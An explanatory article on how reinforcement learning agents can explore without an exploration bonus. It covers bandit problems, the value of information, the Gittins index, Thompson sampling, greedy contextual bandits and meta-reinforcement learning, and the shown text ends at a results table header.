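# Exploration by AI agents without an exploration reward, and what earlier training must supply

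## What exploration is, and three ways in which its reward can be absent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings return a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. An agent explores when it chooses an action at least partly because the outcome will inform later choices. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far may never find what works better, so designers usually add something that encourages unfamiliar actions, such as random moves or extra reward for novelty. Some agents try unfamiliar actions without any such encouragement. Researchers disagree about when this happens and how much of it is due to earlier training.

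### A machine with two levers

A slot machine with two levers can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Each lever pays one coin or nothing, with a fixed probability that the player does not know. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. The agent is the program that picks a lever. Its policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what it has seen so far to its next action. The reward is 1 if the pull yields a coin and 0 if it doesn't. Ten pulls make an episode, which is one attempt at a task from start to reset.

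The return is the sum of rewards over a stated period, with later rewards weighted by a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, three pulls that pay 0, 1 and 1 give a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. With γ = 0, only the payout from the next pull counts.

During training, the learning algorithm changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Deployment is the period after training, when the agent acts and its weights no longer change. The agent can still choose differently on its tenth pull than on its first, because the policy's input includes the record of earlier pulls.

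Now suppose ten pulls of the left lever have produced six coins, and two pulls of the right lever have produced one. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best so far, which is the left lever. But two pulls are little evidence. If the right lever pays nine times in ten, an agent that never pulls it again will never find out. If it pays one time in ten, each further pull costs about half a coin. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) calls this trade-off a crucial open problem in the field.

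### Telling exploration from noise

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, define exploration by its aim, which is to acquire information about how the environment works or what rewards it gives. Nobody can observe that aim from outside, so an agent that seems to be exploring may be choosing at random or may have learned the odds badly. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* describes this problem in a common family of models, where a single parameter sets how random the choices are. Because that parameter cannot separate exploration from noise, "poor learning looks like exploration".

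A better test is whether the agent prefers the more informative of two actions with the same expected immediate payoff. This equal-payoff test rests on a remark by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, that "when all else is equal, a directed explorer will always explore". A directed explorer is biased towards information, whereas in random exploration, noise in the decision sometimes leads the agent to choose the lesser-known option by chance.

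*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014) introduced a version of the test for people, called the Horizon Task. Players choose between two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points, with different average payouts. The experimenters dictate the first four pulls. In some games, they have the player try one machine once and the other three times, so the machine tried once is the more informative one to try next. The player then gets either one free choice or six. Dictating the early pulls matters because people who choose freely favour the better machine, so the machine they know least about is usually also the one that looks worse.

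Feng and colleagues write the probability of choosing the left machine as

p(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A·ΔI + B) / (√2·σ)))

ΔR is the left machine's lead in average points so far. ΔI is +1 if the left machine is the more informative, −1 if the right one is, and 0 if they are equal. B is any habit of favouring the left side, and σ is the amount of noise. A measures the pull of information, in points. (The psychologists call A an "information bonus", but it is a number fitted to people's choices. Nobody paid the players for information.)

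In the equal-payoff test, ΔR = 0. If we ignore the side habit B, the probability of choosing the informative machine is 1 / (1 + exp(−A / (√2·σ))), which exceeds one half only if A is positive. Raising σ moves this probability towards one half but never past it, so an agent cannot pass the test by being more random.

In the experiment, both A and σ were larger when players had six choices ahead of them than when they had one. People sought information more when they could use it, and their choices also became noisier, which the 2014 paper treats as a second way of exploring. *Balancing exploration and exploitation with information and randomization* (Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that many organisms use both. The equal-payoff test does not detect the second way, so an agent that becomes more random in order to learn would fail it. Passing the test is good evidence of information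 seeking, but an agent that fails may still be randomising deliberately. To find out, one would have to check whether its randomness rises when information is useful and falls when it is not.

The games with a single free choice also serve as a control. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that a player with one choice left cannot benefit from what they learn from it. Someone who still prefers the lesser-known machine has a taste for ambiguity. A preference for the informative action is convincing evidence of exploration when it grows with the number of choices remaining.

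Consider how three quite different agents would fare.

An agent that chooses between two levers by flipping a coin picks the informative one half the time. It will learn about both levers because each pull gives it information, but it did not choose them for that reason. Similarly, a language model that draws each word at random from a list of likely ones varies its output without needing curiosity.

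An agent that repeatedly walks into a wall learns from the first bump that the wall is there. The tenth bump teaches it nothing new, so if trying a new direction takes no more effort, the agent fails the test. Rentschler and Roberts saw this in their own agents on a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal to reach. In the worst failures, the agents wasted their time on moves that ran into walls. Wandering is harder to detect. An agent that is lost or drifting may cover a lot of new ground without choosing any of it for what it would teach, and a count of squares visited would overstate its exploration. Rentschler and Roberts use both visit counts and average reward as signs of exploration. Average reward is the better sign, though still indirect.

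The child learning where her friends hide is Rentschler and Roberts's own example. She remembers the places that worked and also tries less familiar ones, because what she finds may help her in later rounds. If two hiding places seem equally likely and she has never checked one of them, she will check that one if she is exploring, and this preference should fade in the last round. Experiments with young people fit the first prediction. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, participants picked apples from trees, knowing more about the quality of some trees than others. When they could pick six apples in a row, their first pick favored the less familiar trees more than it did in the short version, even when this meant a lower expected value.

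The test can mislead when applied choice by choice. In *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* (Alméras, Chambon and Wyart, 2026), people drew coloured shapes from two sources and were paid only for a correct answer at the end about which colour went with which source. Until about the seventh draw, they favoured the source they were more sure of and drew from it several times in a row, which an ideal sampler would not do. After that, they leaned towards the source they were less sure of. They were gathering information throughout, though not in the most efficient order, and an observer who scored only draws two to five would have wrongly concluded that they were incurious.

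### How designers usually produce exploration

Exploration in most reinforcement learning systems needs no special explanation, because somebody put it there.

The simplest method is random action. Under the rule called ε-greedy, the agent takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. With two levers and ε = 0.1, the agent keeps pulling the worse-looking lever one time in twenty, however much it already knows. Random action also scales badly. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the time a random walk needs to reach a far corner of an environment can grow exponentially.

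Optimism about the unknown is more directed. The designer has the agent score each lever by its estimated payoff plus an amount that shrinks as pulls accumulate, so that a lever with few pulls looks good until experience proves otherwise. (A relative of this method, Thompson sampling, draws one hypothesis about the world from current beliefs and takes the action that is best under it.)

An exploration bonus, or curiosity bonus, is extra reward for novelty, surprise or reduced uncertainty, added to the task's own reward. One well-known design that Amin and colleagues describe rewards the agent for its errors in predicting what its own actions will do. As the predictions improve, the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on. If the bonus fades too fast, the agent stops exploring too early, and if it outweighs the task reward, the agent explores for too long.

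If an agent has a built-in incentive to explore, that incentive explains why it tries the right-hand lever. The interesting cases are agents without one, and the details of how they were trained and tested need checking. Rentschler and Roberts trained their agents purely to maximise task reward, with no bonus or other incentive to explore. But they generated the training data by having an agent act uniformly at random, and before each test they filled the agent's memory with more random play. The agent made its own choices at test, but the engineers had already put random exploration into its training data and memory.

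### Three jobs that reward does

"Nothing rewards the agent for exploring" can mean several things, because the word reward covers at least three jobs.

Reward can be a training signal. When pulling a lever releases a coin, the learning algorithm changes the agent's weights to make that pull more likely. This works even if the agent doesn't perceive the coin. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) covers the case in which a designer supplies the learning signal and may observe more than the agent does.

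Reward can also be a number that the agent reads while acting. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* makes reward part of what the agent perceives. So does much of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one policy over many tasks so that it can learn each new task from its experience of that task. In the standard set-up described in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), the policy's input at every step includes the previous action and the resulting reward, since the agent has to work out what the new task rewards. Once the weights are fixed, reward affects behaviour only through this input.

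And reward can be a bonus for exploring, as in the curiosity designs.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which reward exists but the agent cannot observe it. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby at the left end and a large coin farther away at the right end. Pressing a button turns on a display of coin rewards but incurs a negative reward. If the agent takes a coin with the display off, the reward still counts towards its return, but the agent doesn't see it. The best policy is to ignore the button and walk to the large coin, but the agent must first turn on the display to discover this. An optimistic agent never does, because it assumes that both coins are highly rewarding and takes the nearer one. With the display off, it sees nothing that would correct its estimate, so it keeps taking the same coin.

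### Three kinds of absence

Three conditions follow, and the difference between them matters for every experiment in this field.

**No exploration bonus.** The task provides rewards, and the agent may see all of them, but none are for novelty or information as such. The two-lever machine is an example if coins are the only reward. A strict version also rules out built-in random actions and built-in optimism.

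**No reward observed.** There is a task, and reward may be accumulating, but the agent observes none of it, as in the corridor with the display off. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that standard theory excludes this case by assuming that the agent always observes its rewards. If rewards are never observable, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the problem "hopeless", because every policy is the best one under some reward function that the agent cannot rule out. Experience then gives the agent no grounds for preferring one action to another, so any grounds must come from elsewhere, such as earlier training or an instruction like the one given to the people drawing coloured shapes.

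**No task given.** Nobody has set a goal, and no reward function is in force. The agent is simply somewhere, able to act.

An agent with no task has no task reward to observe, but an agent can also have a task and observe no reward from it, as the corridor shows. In either case, the agent may still receive an exploration bonus. The phrase "reward-free" causes confusion because people use it loosely for having no task, observing no task reward, and receiving no bonus.

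Jin and colleagues use "reward-free exploration" for an agent that explores before anyone has specified a reward function. Their algorithm still learns from reward, but it makes that reward up. For each state and time step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, and it uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method to find policies that get there. It then replays those policies to collect data. It receives a real reward function only afterwards, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data without acting again. Not knowing the task in advance increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of S, the number of states.

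In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the agent observes no reward values while it explores, but it maximises an "exploration-driven" reward of its own. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) uses the same technique and states that the agent maximises a cumulative exploration bonus. Amin and colleagues instead call exploration reward-free if the task's reward plays no part in choosing the exploratory actions, a definition that includes both blind random walks and curiosity-driven agents. So in the technical literature, a "reward-free" agent may well be one that is rewarded only for exploring.

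| Set-up | Bonus for exploring? | Reward visible while exploring? | Task given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers and grids, Rentschler and Roberts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coloured shapes, Alméras and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Exploration phase, Jin and colleagues | Yes, self-set | Only the self-set reward | Not until afterwards |

Evidence from one row does not carry over to another. An agent that tries new levers while it can see coins fall may stop trying them once someone covers the tray, because it may never have been trained on that input. An algorithm that maps a whole environment before it has a task is driven by a bonus it generates itself, so its behavior is not evidence that exploration continues without a bonus.

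It also matters whether the reward is absent during training or after it, and "reward-free" could describe either case. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reverses the usual order by training agents without reward supervision from a human-designed task and giving them real task rewards only at test. An agent trained on millions of coins and then deployed with the tray covered is in the opposite position.

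## Why an agent that seeks only task reward may still seek information

An agent without an exploration bonus can still have a reason to try an unfamiliar lever if it can use what it learns on later pulls. A small calculation shows when the lever is worth trying.

### What one pull can teach, measured in coins

Suppose the left lever pays half a coin on every pull. The right lever either pays a full coin on every pull, with probability 0.3, or never pays, and the agent doesn't know which. The right lever's average payoff is 0.3 coins, so an agent with one pull left should choose the left lever. An agent with T pulls that never tries the right lever earns 0.5T coins.

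The alternative is to pull the right lever once and then stay with whichever lever is better. If the right lever is good, the agent earns T coins. If it is bad, the agent wastes one pull and earns half a coin on each of the others. On average, it earns

0.3T + 0.7 × 0.5(T − 1) = 0.65T − 0.35

With two pulls, this comes to 0.95 coins, compared with 1.0 for playing safe, so trying is worse. Trying is better with three pulls, at 1.6 coins compared with 1.5, and with ten, at 6.15 compared with 5.

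The trial pull costs 0.2 coins on average, the difference between 0.5 and 0.3. Afterwards the agent averages 0.65 coins per pull instead of 0.5, because it takes the full coin when there is one and falls back on the half coin when there isn't. That gain of 0.15 on each remaining pull is where the value of information comes from. The value of information is the expected gain in later reward from knowing an action's outcome before choosing again, which here is 0.15(T − 1). More generally, if the safe lever pays s and the other lever is good with a probability p smaller than s, trying it pays when

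p(1 − s)(T − 1) > s − p

In a ten-pull game, an agent that has not yet tried the right-hand lever should try it on the eighth pull, with two more to come, but not on the ninth. So an agent that cares only about coins will show the pattern that marks real exploration, which is a preference for the informative option that fades as fewer choices remain.

The same holds if the pulls never end but coins are discounted by a factor of γ per pull. Playing safe is then worth 0.5/(1 − γ), and trying first is worth (0.3 + 0.35γ)/(1 − γ). Trying first is better when γ exceeds 0.2/0.35, or about 0.57. In this example, discounting by γ gives both plans the same values as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) pulls, so γ = 0.9 is equivalent to having ten pulls.

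*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) traces the value of information to decision theory in the 1960s and credits Dearden and colleagues with bringing it into reinforcement learning in 1998. They limited the value of what an action can teach to the amount the agent would gain by learning the action's true value. In the two-lever example, a single pull reveals that value, so the information is worth the full limit. It is worth less when the lever is noisier. Suppose a good right lever pays a coin nine times in ten and a bad one pays once in ten. Knowing which kind it is would be worth 0.12 coins per remaining pull, but pulling it once and then committing to whichever lever looks better is worth only 0.08, because a bad lever can also pay a coin.

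Information has no value to an agent that seeks only task reward if no possible outcome would change what the agent does next. Suppose the left lever is known to give a reward above 0.4, and the right lever gives either 0.4 or 0.1. Pulling the right lever to find out which would waste a pull, but a novelty bonus would reward the agent for doing it anyway. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states more generally that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that stands in the way of higher future returns, and leaves irrelevant parts of the environment unexplored.

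### Treating beliefs as part of the state

The calculation was easy because one pull removed all uncertainty. With noisy levers, the agent has to consider what it will believe after the next pull, what it would do then, what it would learn from that, and so on.

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, describes an environment by its states, the rewards for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to other states. A slot machine has only one state, because pulling the lever doesn't change the machine, but it does change what the agent knows. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process therefore makes the agent's beliefs part of the state. Each action can then change both the environment's state and the agent's beliefs, and Bayes' rule determines the new beliefs from what the agent observes. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse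 Sampling* (2019) calls this combination of state and belief a hyper-state and notes that backwards induction, which solves the last decision first and works back, can find the best policy.

If s is the ordinary state and b the belief, the value of a hyper-state is

V(s, b) = max over a of [ r(s, a, b) + γ · E V(s′, b′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward that the agent expects from action a, and E averages over the possible next states s′ and next beliefs b′. For the two levers with γ = 0.9, the agent's future is worth 10 coins once it knows that the right lever is good, and 5 once it knows that the lever is bad. Pulling the right lever now is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5) = 6.15. Pulling the left lever now and trying the right one on the next pull is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.15, or about 6.04, so the agent should try the right lever immediately.

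This equation contains no bonus, and the agent doesn't need one, because the term for the future already includes the coins that better knowledge will bring. That term is about 0.31 coins higher for the right lever than for the left, which outweighs the 0.2 coins lost on the pull itself. Adding a bonus would count the value of that information twice. With only two pulls left, for example, an extra 0.1 for trying the right lever would be enough to make the agent try it, reducing its average total from 1.0 coins to 0.95.

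"Best" here means best given the agent's starting beliefs, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the plan will be too. An agent that gives the right lever a 1% chance of being good will consider it worth trying only if it has at least 100 pulls, and an agent that is certain the lever is bad will never try it.

### The Gittins index

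For one family of problems, the best policy is much simpler to find. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that an agent can score each lever without looking at the others, and then pull the one with the highest score.

The score, now called the Gittins index, has a natural reading as a rent. Imagine that the agent must pay a fixed fee for each pull of a lever and may walk away at any time. The index is the highest fee at which playing is still worthwhile. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, also give it as a ratio:

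index = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted number of pulls until stopping)

The safe lever's index is 0.5 under any stopping rule. For the right lever, stopping after one pull gives 0.3, and so does never stopping. The best rule is to continue only if the first pull gives a reward, which makes the index 0.3/(1 − 0.7γ). At γ = 0.5 the index is 0.46, so the agent chooses the safe lever. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.81, far above the right lever's average reward of 0.3. The two levers' indices are equal at γ ≈ 0.57, the same threshold as before.

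The gap between 0.81 and 0.3 consists entirely of coins the agent expects to collect later, because it can stop if the lever pays poorly. A psychologist who fitted a model to this agent's choices might well mistake the gap for an exploration bonus. Being able to stop also makes uncertainty attractive. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that, for payoffs that follow a bell curve, the index never falls as the agent's initial uncertainty about the lever rises.

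Replacing the index with something simpler, such as the expected gain from one more look, can fail. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example. An agent has one open box containing a prize of 10. It can open two others at a cost of 1 each, and it may keep only one prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5. Otherwise each is empty.

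If the agent could open only one box, it should choose box 1, which has an expected net gain of 1, against 0.6 for box 2. If it can open both, it should start with box 2. Opening box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, earns 11.4 on average, while the reverse order earns 11.3. An agent that starts with box 1 and finds 14 misses its chance at 18, because opening box 2 is then no longer worth the fee. The indices, 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, correctly put box 2 first. The loss from choosing the wrong order is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

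### Why the exact answer usually costs too much

The index greatly reduces the computation needed. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits* (2021), computing it takes roughly S³ operations per lever, where S is the number of states a lever can be in. For ten levers with 100 states each, that is about ten million operations. Planning for all ten levers together would mean considering 100¹⁰ combinations of states.

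Few problems allow this shortcut. Scully and Terenin quote the researcher Tor Lattimore, who calls those that do the "miraculous case". According to *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016), such an index exists only for discounted rewards. The levers must also be independent, so that pulling one neither changes the others nor teaches the agent anything about them. A maze doesn't meet this condition, because each move changes which moves the agent can make next.

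Outside that case the agent has to plan over hyper-states, whose number grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With two levers that either pay or don't on each pull, ten pulls can produce 4¹⁰ different records, slightly more than a million. The order of the pulls doesn't matter on a slot machine, so the agent can keep only the totals, which have 286 possible combinations after ten pulls. In a maze the order usually does matter, and the agent may also be uncertain about where each move leads.

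Practical planners therefore approximate the best policy. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a method that samples possible futures from the agent's beliefs instead of listing them all. The method provably converges to the best policy, but only as the number of samples approaches infinity. Another option is to do the heavy computation beforehand, by training a network over many tasks until it approximates the best policy.

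### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling avoids most of the planning because the agent samples one hypothesis at a time, plans as if it were true, and updates its beliefs before sampling the next. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) describes the method as an approximation to the policy that takes beliefs fully into account. In the two-lever example, the agent samples the hypothesis "the right lever is good" 30% of the time and pulls the right lever. The rest of the time, it pulls the left lever.

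The agent never works out what a pull would teach it, so the number of pulls left doesn't affect its choice. It tries the right lever 30% of the time even on its last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns. The table shows the average number of coins for each way of playing.

| Pulls | Never try the right lever | Try it first | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
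| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | 5.82 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 64.65 | 64.30 |

An agent that plans for information earns the larger of the first two amounts in every row. Thompson sampling does poorly in short games and very well in long ones, where it earns at most 0.35 coins less in total than the best plan.

Thompson sampling also fails the equal-payoff test. Raise the right lever's chance of being good to one half, so that both levers pay 0.5 on average. A planning agent will always choose the right lever if it has another pull to come, because trying it now costs nothing. Thompson sampling chooses it half the time, just as a coin flip would. The agent still learns about both levers, and its choices become less random as its uncertainty shrinks, but it doesn't favour an action for being informative. (Rentschler and Roberts attribute some of their own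 agents' exploration to what they call a pseudo-Thompson sampling effect.)

Thompson sampling needs beliefs that the agent can sample from and a way of finding the best action under each sampled hypothesis. It also relies on useful information coming from actions that are best under at least one hypothesis, and it can fail badly otherwise. For example, suppose an agent has ten pulls and eleven levers. Exactly one of the first ten levers pays a coin on every pull. The eleventh never pays, but it lights up a sign pointing to the one that does. A planning agent pulls the eleventh lever first and then collects nine coins. Thompson sampling never pulls it, because under every hypothesis the best action is to pull one of the other ten. It tries those one by one until it finds the one that pays, and collects 5.5 coins on average.

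The corridor with a coin display, described earlier, is worse still. Whatever the coins are worth, an agent that already knew their values would not give up reward to turn on the display. An agent that uses Thompson sampling therefore never turns it on and, like the optimistic agent, never learns the coins' values.

### Greedy agents that end up trying everything

A greedy agent always takes the action that currently looks best. On the two-lever machine, it never pulls the right lever, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. Yet greedy agents sometimes learn about all their options because their circumstances keep changing.

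A doctor must choose between two drugs for one patient after another. Each patient has a measurement x, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Drug A changes the patient's health by a·x and drug B by b·x, but the doctor doesn't know a or b. If she believes a is larger, A looks better for patients with x = +1 and B looks better for patients with x = −1. If she believes b is larger, the reverse is true. Either way, she prescribes each drug to about half of her patients and learns about both, although she never gives anyone a drug she considers worse.

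This is a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the agent sees some information about each case before choosing. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give a condition under which variety does the work of exploration. They call it covariate diversity. If X is the list of measurements for a random patient, there must be a positive number λ₀ such that, for every direction u,

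smallest eigenvalue of E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ≥ λ₀

The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} selects only the patients on one side of a dividing line, such as those for whom drug A currently looks better. The condition requires that, wherever the line falls, the patients on that side vary in every direction. A greedy agent therefore picks each drug with at least some fixed probability, however wrong its estimates are, and sees patients varied enough to correct those estimates.

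Bastani and colleagues measure regret, the total reward lost compared with someone who knew the drugs' true effects from the start. They prove that, for two options, the greedy agent's regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of patients, the best rate any algorithm can achieve. The proof also assumes that patients arrive independently from a fixed distribution, that rewards depend linearly on the measurements, and that not too many patients fall close to the line where the drugs are equally good.

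The diversity condition is stricter than it looks. It fails if one entry of X is the same for everybody, because some direction u then leaves no patients on its side of the line. Yet a constant entry is the normal way to represent a drug that is better or worse for all patients. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, object that the condition forces even the best policy to use every option regularly.

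Kannan and colleagues instead assume that an adversary may choose the cases, but that random noise then shifts each measurement slightly. If a single formula predicts the reward of every option, a greedy agent needs no initial data, because every choice gives it information about all the options. If each option has its own formula, the agent needs a few initial observations of each one. Without them, unlucky early results can make an option look so bad that the noise hardly ever makes it look best. They give examples in which regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, with a probability that doesn't shrink over time.

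Greedy agents have done well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. A later theoretical paper, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020), shows that under diversity conditions the greedy algorithm almost matches the best average regret of any algorithm on the same problem.

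Without variety, greedy agents can get stuck for good. Bastani and colleagues describe a seller who always charges the price that currently looks most profitable. With some probability, the seller settles on a poor price at which sales match the forecast, and so never discovers that its estimates for other prices are wrong. Their remedy, an algorithm called Greedy-First, starts out greedy and switches to deliberate exploration if a statistical test shows that its estimates are not improving fast enough.

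A greedy agent in a varied world does not explore in the sense used here, because it does not consider what it might learn when it chooses. Someone who only counted how often it tried each option could mistakenly conclude that it does. An experimenter could distinguish it from an agent that does explore by holding the circumstances fixed. If every patient has x = +1, the greedy doctor will keep prescribing the drug that looks better, while a planning agent with enough patients ahead may still try the other one.

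### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward. They expect perception, language, social intelligence and several other abilities to arise because maximising reward in a complex environment requires them. They do not discuss exploration separately, but they mention that gathering information uses resources, such as the energy and time it takes to turn one's head and check for a predator.

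The two-lever example shows how the argument would extend to exploration. Information leads to more coins later, so an agent that maximises coins will give up some now to get information when it expects to gain more than it loses. Mathematically, this holds only if the agent has a long enough horizon, usable beliefs and enough computing power.

The objective sets the agent's horizon. Silver and colleagues allow a sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum or an average. With a discount factor of 0.5, the horizon is so short that an agent that maximises reward never tries the right lever. This is the correct choice under that objective, even though on three machines in ten the agent misses an extra half coin on every pull, forever. Maximising reward therefore produces exploration only where exploring increases expected reward within the horizon.

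The agent's beliefs are harder to explain, because it needs some idea of how likely the right lever is to be good before trying it. Silver and colleagues accept that agents can need innate knowledge of this kind in some environments, giving the example of a newborn gazelle that must run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. They also accept that such knowledge is limited and cannot come from the agent's own experience. For an artificial agent, it has to come from the designer or from earlier training.

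Any real agent has limited computing power. Silver and colleagues include this limit in their definition, along with the fact that the world doesn't wait while the agent thinks. A lion, for example, keeps moving. Such an agent can solve the Bayes-adaptive problem exactly only in small cases, so it may explore too little, too much or in the wrong places even while doing its best to maximise reward.

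Peterson and Verstynen (2021), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, take this difficulty as a reason to abandon the approach and argue that exploration should aim at learning for its own sake, not at reward. In a two-pull game on the two-lever machine, that would be a mistake, because exploring gives up more reward than the knowledge brings in. Their proposal is more attractive when an agent cannot estimate the value of information, because curiosity doesn't require that estimate.

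Silver and colleagues distinguish an agent that already maximises reward from one that is still learning to. Their hypothesis concerns what maximising reward involves. They separately conjecture that powerful learners in rich environments will learn to do it in practice. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

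*Reward Is Not Enough* illustrates the problem with a young bird that learns to sing. An obvious design gives the bird more reward the better its song sounds. But the bird has to divide its time between practising and looking for food. A bird that sings badly gets little reward from practice, so if it learns from recent rewards it may stop practising, even though it needs practice most. A bird that could foresee the rewards of singing well as an adult would keep practising. The two-lever machine poses the same difficulty for a learning algorithm. If the policy being trained always pulls the left lever, it receives half a coin every time and never gets a reward that would make it more likely to pull the right lever.

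## How training over many tasks stores exploration in a fixed policy

A learning algorithm can avoid getting stuck on the left lever by training one policy on many machines and making it try the right lever on some of them. If trying the right lever raises the average total reward, training makes the policy more likely to try it, and the policy keeps this behavior after its weights stop changing.

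### A table with three rows

Take a thousand two-lever machines with ten pulls each. The left lever always pays half a coin. The right lever pays a full coin on every pull on 300 of the machines and never pays on the other 700. The policy is a small table:

| Record of the right lever | Next action |
|---|---|
| Not tried yet | Pull the right lever |
| Paid a coin | Pull the right lever again |
| Paid nothing | Pull the left lever from now on |

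Over the thousand machines, this table collects 6,150 coins, with 3,000 from the good machines and 3,150 from the bad ones. A policy that never touches the right lever collects 5,000. A learning algorithm that finds the policy with the highest total will therefore learn this table. It needs no formula for the value of information and no estimate of how many levers are good, because the totals already reflect the mix of good and bad machines.

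At deployment, the agent only looks up the row that matches its record. It pulls the right lever first because the first row lists that action. It doesn't weigh advantages and disadvantages, because that was done during training. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) call such a computation "amortized (or pre-computed)".

Suppose a procedure that takes a lot of computation, such as planning over beliefs, would choose the action π\*(h) after the history h. Training amortises this procedure if it finds weights w for which the network's output f_w(h) is close to π\*(h) on the histories the agent is likely to meet. The deployed agent then evaluates f_w once per step instead of running the procedure.

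A stored answer can go out of date. If the table is used on machines where only one right lever in a hundred is good, the agent still tries the right lever first and averages about 4.56 coins over ten pulls, compared with 5 from pulling only the left lever. If someone instead cuts the original game to a single pull, the agent still chooses the right lever and averages 0.3 coins instead of 0.5. An agent that made a new plan using accurate beliefs would avoid both losses. Adding the number of remaining pulls to the table would fix the second problem if training included short games.

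The first row is also hard to learn until the policy has learned the other two. Early in training, a policy that picks levers at random after the first pull averages 3.9 coins if it starts with the right lever and 4.1 if it starts with the left. Exploring loses coins until the policy has learned to use the result, so an algorithm that stops exploring too early will settle on the left lever. In Ortega and colleagues' training recipe, the policy starts out random and becomes less random only gradually, which gives the algorithm time to learn what the worse-looking actions lead to.

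With noisy levers, the table soon becomes unmanageable. If either lever may or may not pay on each pull, a ten-pull game needs 715 rows, one for each combination of wins and losses on the two levers that the agent might have before a pull. A hundred-pull game needs about 4.4 million. A neural network with a memory can replace the table because it can respond sensibly to records similar to those in its training.

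### The training procedure

Two groups published this approach in 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues, in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both train a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from each step to the next and updates them as it goes. These numbers are its memory. A block is a run of one or more episodes on the same task. (Duan and colleagues call it a trial, and Wang and colleagues call it an episode.) The procedure is as follows:

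1. Draw a task at random, such as a machine with new payout probabilities, and clear the network's memory.
2. Let the network act for the whole block. Its input at each step includes its previous action and the resulting reward. If an episode ends within the block, the environment resets but the memory does not.
3. Add up the reward over the whole block, with later rewards discounted.
4. Change the weights so that actions followed by higher totals become more likely.
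5. Repeat with new tasks, often many thousands of them, and then freeze the weights.
6. Deploy the network on a task it has never seen. From then on, only its memory changes.

The name RL² refers to two kinds of learning, one inside the other. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights slowly over many tasks. The trained network then learns each new task quickly by updating its memory.

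Exploration depends mainly on the second and third steps. Suppose that each pull of a lever is an episode of its own. If training credited each pull only with its own coin, it would favour the left lever, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. When it adds up the whole block, the first pull also gets credit for the nine that follow. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes this as an implicit need to explore quickly in order to do well in later episodes. (Rentschler and Roberts removed recurring tasks, memory and credit across episodes in turn, and found the last less essential than this reasoning suggests.)

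### What the first agents learned

Duan and colleagues tested their network on slot machines with up to 50 levers, drawing each lever's payout probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the average number of coins over 1,000 new machines for three of their nine set-ups.

| Levers | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
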